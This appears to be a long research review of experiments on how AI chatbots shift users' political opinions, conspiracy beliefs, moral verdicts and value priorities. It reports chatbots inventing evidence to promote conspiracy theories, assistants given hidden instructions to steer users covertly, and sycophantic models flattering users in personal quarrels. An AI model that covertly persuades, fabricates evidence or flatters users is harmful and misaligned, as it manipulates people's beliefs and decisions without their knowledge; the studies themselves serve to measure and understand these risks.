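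The companies' own tests cover only part of the problem. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts written with five different slants, and Anthropic asks its models to argue opposing positions on paired prompts. Both tests use single messages and vary the slant of the question but not the identity of the user, so they can miss changes like the one between the two versions of Grok. According to Timoneda, Grok's average position stayed flat while the group of users it agreed with changed. An audit in one language can also miss differences between languages. In research that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

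Auditors could run weekly tests using scripted users with different politics, which can expose some of this. But a script of a few turns cannot reproduce months of conversation, in which a chatbot with a memory may have learned about a user's job, faith and family quarrels as well as their politics. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) imagines French voters asking a chatbot whom to vote for, based on their past conversations, on 18 April 2027, the day of the first round of the presidential election. Regulators in France and elsewhere in Europe are developing new audit methods, but no standard set of questions includes that one, because the answer depends on a history that only the user and the company hold.

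Volunteers could ask such questions twice in their own accounts, once with the chatbot's memory on and once with it off, and send both answers to researchers. The researchers could then compare the answers to see how much the memory had changed the reply. Volunteers would have to share some very private conversations, though, and those who agreed might not be typical of the people who confide in a chatbot most.

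## Experiments with a single persuasive conversation

A chatbot's slant matters only if it shifts the views of the people who talk to it. In most experiments on this, researchers recruit people online and ask how strongly they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to one that chats about something unrelated, such as travel. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' second ratings is a fair estimate of the argument's effect. Some researchers ask again weeks later to see how much of the difference remains.

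This line of work began with conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and why they accepted it, then had a chatbot argue against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Later trials found a similar immediate drop. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with GPT-4o in which belief fell by about 12 points on average, a little over a fifth of its starting level.

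### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied the design to politics with 76,977 British adults, 707 issues and 19 language models instructed to persuade. Participants had to complete only two turns to be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, or nearly 0.4 SD if the SD is 25 points, as in the nuclear power example. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

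Model size made a modest difference. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Giving the chatbot information about the user, which in some versions included age, party and starting opinion, added only 0.4 points. This is weak support for the common fear of messages tailored to each voter.

Extra training could have a larger effect. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn it scored at least a dozen possible replies, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o dated seven months apart, and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. An ordinary product update can therefore make an assistant more persuasive,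 whether or not its maker intends it.

Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, were the most persuasive kind of argument. Chatbots told to offer facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing were both less effective than the basic instruction to persuade. Nine minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot can't test the influence of a bond that takes months to form, so these results don't show that a companion's warmth adds little to its influence.

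The emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given a different instruction. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

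Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people compete with AI to examine how the volume of text affects persuasion. The strongest human competitors were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. But a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 almost instantly. The researchers later coached the debaters for eight hours and limited one version of the AI to human speed and length. That version did no better than the coached debaters. A voice companion, which can talk only as fast as its user can listen, may therefore have less of an advantage than a text chatbot.

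The same researchers also found that the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

### Firm opinions and unfamiliar questions

People change their views less when they have already made up their minds. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by only 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study. People who had opposed the candidate changed their views more than existing supporters.

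In Massachusetts, however, similar conversations moved opinion on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs by at least 10 points. Scientific American reports that 500 people took part there. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. Ballot measures are also among the contests where Claude's users were especially likely to ask for help deciding.

Lin and colleagues had told the chatbots to keep to the facts, but Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied (the United States, Canada and Poland).

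Vargiu and Nai describe a shift of 2 or 3 points as larger than the average effect of political advertising. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the two directly on three policy issues and found that a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds was just as persuasive as a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model is now old, so a current one might do better. Still, part of the effect in all these experiments may come simply from getting someone to pay attention to a political argument.

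In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) let 1,983 Americans choose an issue that mattered to them. Each then talked to a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. After up to four exchanges, participants' own positions had not measurably changed, even when the chatbot disagreed, but their feelings about the parties had. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 5 points, compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Nearly all of these effects had disappeared a month later, so effects do not always last as they did in Lin and colleagues' study, where a third remained.

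The participant's role in the conversation also affects the result. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), some participants defended their own view against a chatbot and others argued against their own view. Those who defended their own view moved further towards the other side. For those who argued against it, talking to the chatbot shifted opinion no more than writing an essay alone. However, only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays, too few to rule out a modest difference.

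### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Persuasive chatbots would be less worrying if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones. Costello and colleagues tested whether they are, with 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false.

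One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, confidence fell to 10%.

Most people's beliefs changed much less than this. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the chatbot's claims that were false when it promoted the theory.

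| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to stay accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the instruction to stay accurate, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as well as it refuted them. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The researchers had chosen people who were unsure, so the starting answers varied little, with a standard deviation (SD) of only about 11 points. This makes the shifts look very large when expressed in SDs, at more than 1 SD in each direction. If opinions in the wider population had an SD of 25 points, a shift of 12 points would be about half an SD.

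In the study without safeguards, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments in favour moved 7% that far. Corrections also worked. Participants who had just heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot had misled them, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what the person had heard, which would rarely happen in ordinary life.

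Instructing GPT-4o to stay accurate cut its success in promoting the theories by roughly two-thirds but had little effect on its success in refuting them. In 15% of the conversations it did not argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. The remaining effect came largely from true facts arranged to suggest a false conclusion. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, limiting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements was also only a partial remedy.

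Unlike the models in the table, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in most conversations, even though the researchers had told it to promote them and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that is hard to use for this purpose, though the results for Claude, Gemini and Grok show that their developers had not done so.

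Participants were also more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share who said they would publicly post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that share by at most 9 points. The posts were mock posts, but if people are equally careful online, false beliefs would spread from chatbot users to non-users more slowly than corrections would.

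People who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Age made no reliable difference, which is some evidence that older people are not easier for AI to persuade, at least among those who take online surveys.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Some AI systems offer opinions while a person is writing, without any conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that was set to favour one side. The posts these people wrote leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

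Researchers at Cornell University have since found the same effect on political questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which an assistant suggested slanted ways to continue a text as they typed. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice the slant. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

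The content of the suggestions only partly explains their effect. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that people's views shifted more than those of others who read the same arguments as a list, and that even people who did not accept the suggestions shifted. One possible reason, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI tend to stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. A pupil who starts a history essay this way may never recall the argument she would otherwise have made.

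Influence during a writing task resembles value drift more than an open debate does, because the person is busy with something else and has no reason to be on guard. But both teams measured attitudes right after the task, so these results don't show whether the shift lasts.

### Which changes of mind are good ones

Some of the changes chatbots cause will be improvements. Someone who stops supporting a policy after learning what it would cost has a better-informed opinion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge such changes without first agreeing on the right answer, by comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses an issue in small groups with people who may disagree, and questions experts. Researchers survey the participants before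 and after.

The benchmark draws on four American polls, with 2,460 participants, about 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, energy, and how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss the same proposals with one of six leading models, while a control group talked to the models about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade, so this experiment is a better guide to the effects of ordinary assistants than experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds.

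Opinions still shifted, though by less than in the experiments with persuasive chatbots. Of those who discussed the proposals, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. There was no such pattern in the control group.

The match is reassuring, but a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge this in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They treat a mismatch as a cause for concern but don't take a match as proof that the influence was good. Using a deliberative poll as the standard also assumes that another random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in much the same way.

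In the polls, deliberation on the American policy questions narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by about 0.3 points on a 0–10 scale, but the chats reduced neither that gap nor the overall spread of opinion. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely than people with opposing views to tell someone what they want to hear. The result for the chats is evidence against Burn-Murdoch's prediction that chatbots will draw people towards the centre, and it comes from real people instead of simulated ones.

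All six models, including Grok 4, moved opinion in similar ways, as if people had heard from a common source. However, Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed since the polls. In the Swedish audit, Grok differed from other models on migration, among other subjects, so the models' influence may vary more than it did in this experiment.

### What paid attention leaves out

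In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to spend several minutes on a subject that many of them would not have raised with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have voluntarily. Suppose a slanted assistant shifts the opinion of anyone who discusses a certain policy with it by 10 points, and 40% of the shift remains a month later. If every adult had that conversation, the average shift after a month would be 4 points. If only one adult in 20 did, it would be 0.2 points, or less than 0.01 SD.

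Participants also heard only one side. Vargiu and Nai note that real campaigns contain many competing messages and that people can ignore sources they dislike. A persuasive chatbot may have much less effect on someone who sees the opposing case the same evening. It could also have much more effect on an isolated person who hears nothing else.

Most of the chatbots openly tried to persuade people. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would do this, which could have made them more sceptical or more willing to play along. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely change their answers to please researchers in online experiments, so much of the immediate shift is probably real. But a change of opinion about one policy does not necessarily change the values behind it, and an experiment with a single conversation cannot show whether the effects of repeated conversations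 accumulate. Velez and colleagues included an openly persuasive conversation in their eight-week trial, so its effect can be compared directly with that of ordinary use.

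## Experiments on moral judgements and value priorities

Persuasive chatbots can shift support for a policy by about ten points in a few minutes. It is harder to test whether they also shift values, because a conversation can change several things that sound alike. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her brother was wrong to miss their mother's birthday for a work trip. She may end up judging him less harshly in this one case. Career success may also matter more to her than usual for the rest of the evening, which is a temporary change in her active priorities. One of her values has changed only if she goes on caring more about achievement for years, in all sorts of decisions.

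Psychologists have good reasons to distinguish activated values from lasting ones. As Rahman and colleagues explain, a person's ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years, but a situation can quickly make some values more prominent. An idea someone has just encountered affects how they interpret the next ambiguous situation, and then its influence weakens. Deliberate exercises, such as asking people to give reasons for a named value, have moved reported priorities by small to medium amounts. Researchers could still detect an effect four weeks after one 30-minute exercise.

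### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

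Participants rated each event, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the event again. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the case and had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. It mostly used questions, encouraging leniency by bringing up the pressure on the wrongdoer, or strictness by bringing up irreversible harm. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

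| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants' ratings moved toward the position the chatbot had argued for and did not move back. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly in either direction. They also infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it.

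A larger problem is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance variation, such as their mood that day, so someone who gives an unusually high or low rating will tend to give one closer to the average next time. This regression to the mean shifts ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments and does not wear off, so it can look just like lasting persuasion. The steady average for the unrelated chats does not rule it out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings cancel out.

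As a rough calculation, suppose that ratings average 5.5 and that two ratings of the same event, two weeks apart, correlate at 0.7. Without any persuasion, ratings that started at 7.48 would then average about 6.9 two weeks later, close to the 6.81 that the study found. Ratings that started at 3.19 would rise to about 3.9, only about half the increase that the study found. On these assumptions, regression to the mean could explain most of the lasting leniency but not all of the lasting strictness, though the evidence for strictness comes from just 26 people.

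Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by comparing ratings in the persuasion condition with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Straight after the chats, only the ratings in the persuasion condition had changed. The immediate effect looks real, although the evidence for leniency only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). But people can probably remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, which would keep the control ratings steady.

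Two weeks later, the control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen significantly, while the persuaded ones had stayed about the same, so the gap between them had begun to narrow. Teng and colleagues nevertheless take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. They do not report the comparison that matters, which is the change from first to last rating against controls that started in the same range. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every event would have avoided the problem, because regression to the mean would then have worked against the chatbot as often as for it.

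The results for punishment also suggest that the chatbot changed something narrower than participants' values. Two weeks later, the persuasive chats had no overall effect on ratings of how severely each wrongdoer deserved to be punished. When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants never recommended significantly milder punishment. Someone who had come to care less about fairness would presumably want to punish favouritism less. Despite its title, the paper measured verdicts on particular cases, and participants rated the same eight events each time, so it does not show whether a milder view of one manager would extend to another.

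### A thinking partner with no side to argue

Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities directly and did not ask the chatbots to persuade anyone. They told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a "thinking partner", named no values in the instructions, and told the models not to recommend a decision. Each participant began by asking what to consider in someone else's dilemma, talked for up to ten minutes, and then wrote advice for that person.

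All three dilemmas set personal goals against obligations to others. One person had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but his partner liked their current city. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old was about to move out of a home where he did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

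Compared with people who read a fixed text, participants shifted towards personal goals by 0.51 SD with ChatGPT, 0.46 SD with Claude and 0.37 SD with Gemini. Almost all of the shift came from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement, the group in Schwartz's circle of values that covers power and achievement. Their unadjusted ratings of self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people, changed little.

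About two-thirds of the fading in the chatbots' effect by the next task came from the chat groups moving back towards their earlier priorities. The rest came from the control group, whose priorities drifted towards personal goals during the session. Without a control group, some of that drift would have looked like a lasting effect of the chatbots.

The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may account for some of the immediate shift. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much they shifted, which makes it unlikely that they were simply following a chatbot they liked.

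People did not become more alike in the values they put first or the advice they wrote, although each person's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another participant's about the same dilemma. By the last task, however, people in the chat groups had become more alike in how sharply they ranked their values, compared with the control group, where people had become less alike in this respect.

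### Why a brief shift in a common direction matters

A shift in values that disappears by the next task can still matter, because people often consult a chatbot when they have a decision to make. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that the values active during a choice are the best predictors of it. A man could accept a job in another city during the shift, and his decision would stand after his priorities returned to normal.

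Suppose a million people a month discuss a choice of this kind with a chatbot, and the shift changes the decision of 2 in every 100. Each month, 20,000 people would choose the personal goal over the social one because of the chatbot. A survey of values a week later might show no change.

Models from three competing companies leaned in the same direction, which makes such effects harder to escape. As with political slant, opposite nudges from different models would partly cancel out, and a user could find a different emphasis by switching models. Values change through sustained experience, and someone who has moved away for a career has different experiences from someone who stayed. The choices might therefore eventually affect lasting values too, although nobody has tested this.

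It is unclear why the three models agreed. Rahman and colleagues suspect that users picked up the Western outlook that audits have found in such systems. The match is imperfect, since the models in the review by Dehghani's group leaned towards self-direction and universalism, whereas these users moved towards power and achievement. The dilemmas may have contributed, since in all three someone's ambitions or independence conflicted with family or a partner. All the participants were American and were advising strangers. Other dilemmas, or people from other countries, might produce a different shift.

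### Flattery in a quarrel

When people ask a chatbot about their own quarrels, they give it only their side, which makes sycophancy easy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

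Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answers, so users contribute to it. In a stress test on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the previous version. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own model to grade the answers. The figures also count excessive praise and giving in to pressure as sycophancy, so they are not directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' rates.

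Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

After discussing a real conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised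 or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a difference to these judgements.

These are again judgements of single cases, and the comparison may overstate the effect of flattery. The study had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral one.

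Cheng and colleagues omitted a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. The disapproving chatbot is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise have asked a sister who says "you should apologise", but not for someone who would have asked nobody.

Cheng and colleagues also found that participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. A company that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has an incentive to keep some sycophancy, regardless of how it affects users' judgement.

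### When flattery does not push people apart

In the models of repeated use, sycophancy drives people with opposite views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they made the decision either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

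The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together after talking to it than those who decided alone. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than deciding alone. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap. The results for moral decisions did not differ significantly from those for other decisions.

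Their explanation is that even a flattering chatbot supplies useful information, and users who expect flattery allow for it. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, the user did not know the chatbot might be flattering her. The explanation also fits the finding that people who used AI less than once a week converged less, perhaps because they had less practice in discounting its praise.

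This is good evidence against rapid polarisation on everyday decisions, but it applies less well to quarrels. A chatbot can explain how a tax schedule works or point out that a stranger might need the money, but it has only the user's account of an argument with their husband, and so has less information with which to correct a one-sided view. Participants in this experiment had also formed their leanings only minutes earlier, whereas people may have defended their side of a family dispute for years.

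The results on preference differ as well. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. However, the ordinary one already flattered them, so users may like some agreement but find more of it tiresome. People may also want comfort when discussing a personal problem and accuracy when money is at stake.

### From a verdict to a lasting value

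Someone can excuse a friend's lie and still value honesty as much as before. A person's priorities can also shift towards achievement for ten minutes without changing any of their moral judgements. Evidence of one kind of change is therefore not evidence of another, and none of these experiments tracked all three kinds of change in the same people.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which comes closest to repeated measurement, had Americans discuss personal problems with an assigned chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one did not change intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. If flattery were steadily making people surer of themselves, this measure should have shown some of the effect. But humility is not one of Schwartz's values, and three weeks is short for a change that normally takes years.

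A better test would give people the same values questionnaire several times over many months, both soon after conversations and after days without any. It would include a group with no chatbot, and would ask about moral cases the chatbot had never discussed, to see whether people's new verdicts carried over to them. It would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between them. Measuring everyone's values beforehand could reduce that to about 1,100 per group, if earlier and later scores correlated at 0.55, as they did over two years in the Australian survey by Lake and colleagues.

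Researchers would also need to examine how much effects vary between people, not just the average. *Measuring Models' Manipulation* describes a study by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues in which more than 1,000 people asked GPT-4o for personal advice. When the model had instructions to serve interests other than the user's, many people's related beliefs barely changed, but some changed a great deal. The median change was 3.3 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 22.

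Researchers could distinguish temporary activation from lasting change by measuring people's value priorities repeatedly. If conversations with a chatbot only activate certain values, people's priorities will jump after each conversation and then return to the same level. If their values are changing, that level will move over the months, and by more than it does among people without the chatbot.

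## Randomised trials lasting weeks

People use an assistant over many days and mostly choose what to ask it. Trials that last for weeks can reproduce some of this, so they come closer to showing the effects of ordinary use than a single arranged conversation does. The trials described here ran for five days to eight weeks. They measured opinions on a policy, attachment to a chatbot and beliefs about AI, and none reports whether people's basic values changed.

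One large trial varied what an assistant covertly argued for, but the arguments barely changed people's opinions on a policy. Another varied how warmly a chatbot behaved, and the warmer manner changed what people believed about AI itself.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, so that people could use it much like ChatGPT. They emailed about five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant through tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Those who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences.

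The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026. For the 1,422 people in the stealth group, they gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. During the final survey, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view, as in the usual persuasion experiments. The other respondents chatted about something unrelated. Of the 632 people assigned to the overt conversation, 514 took the survey.

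Under the hidden instructions, the assistant could mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. For instance, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might have received a sentence about basic income among the tips.

Velez and colleagues picked this policy because they expected opinions on it to change easily. Politicians have said little about it, so many Americans probably have no firm view. It also fits into talk about everyday matters such as money and work, which came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

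| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
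| Seemed biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The overt conversation shifted opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect was 0.034 SD, only just different from zero (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.069). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves about 14 people in 1,000 across the midpoint, which could decide a close vote if the shift lasted until polling day.

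### Why the covert arguments did so little

The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics news story and suggested questions about money, so that the assistant would have more chances to bring up basic income. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention. The researchers also paid participants for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so a similar instruction in a commercial product might reach fewer people.

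Some mentions hedged, or did not argue the assigned side at all. Counting only conversations in which the assistant did argue that side, assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points. The average effect can therefore be split in two:

**share reached × effect on those reached = 0.51 × 0.068 SD ≈ 0.034 SD**

The researchers calculated the 0.068 rather than measuring it separately. They divided the average (intention-to-treat) effect by the share of people who met the argument, assuming that the hidden instructions had no influence on anyone else.

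The split shows that the effect was small only partly because the covert argument was rare. If the argument had moved the people it reached as much as the overt conversation did, the average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The measured shift was about a fifth of that. Reaching every user would only have doubled the effect, unless people who met the argument more often were more persuaded by it.

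Both of the trial's models could shift opinion when they argued openly. In a separate test with 1,000 people, an openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. But a sentence or two in an answer about something else leaves no room for the long, fact-filled exchanges that persuade best, and the user has little reason to dwell on it.

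Fading probably also contributed. The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last encountered the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD. This is only weak evidence of fading, because people who often discuss money may differ from other users, and an opening did not always lead to a mention.

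A pilot in July gives better evidence that the effects fade. For just over a week, the assistant either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account, and the researchers paid participants to raise the subject. The one-sided version moved an index of five attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

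In the pilot, the effect on one of the five items lasted better than the others. Eight weeks later, people who had used the one-sided version still agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful. A belief about what experts think may outlast the attitude that came with it, but the evidence is a single item from a pilot the researchers had not preregistered.

### Whether repetition added anything

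The gap between the stealth group and the others did not widen over the eight weeks, which suggests that the effects of repeated covert arguments did not accumulate. In seven weekly surveys, the estimated effect on a single question about basic income stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend.

Velez and colleagues also used conversations from before the trial to predict which participants would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the top third. This is evidence that the effect doesn't simply grow with each conversation, but the range is too narrow to show what would happen to someone who met the same argument fifty times.

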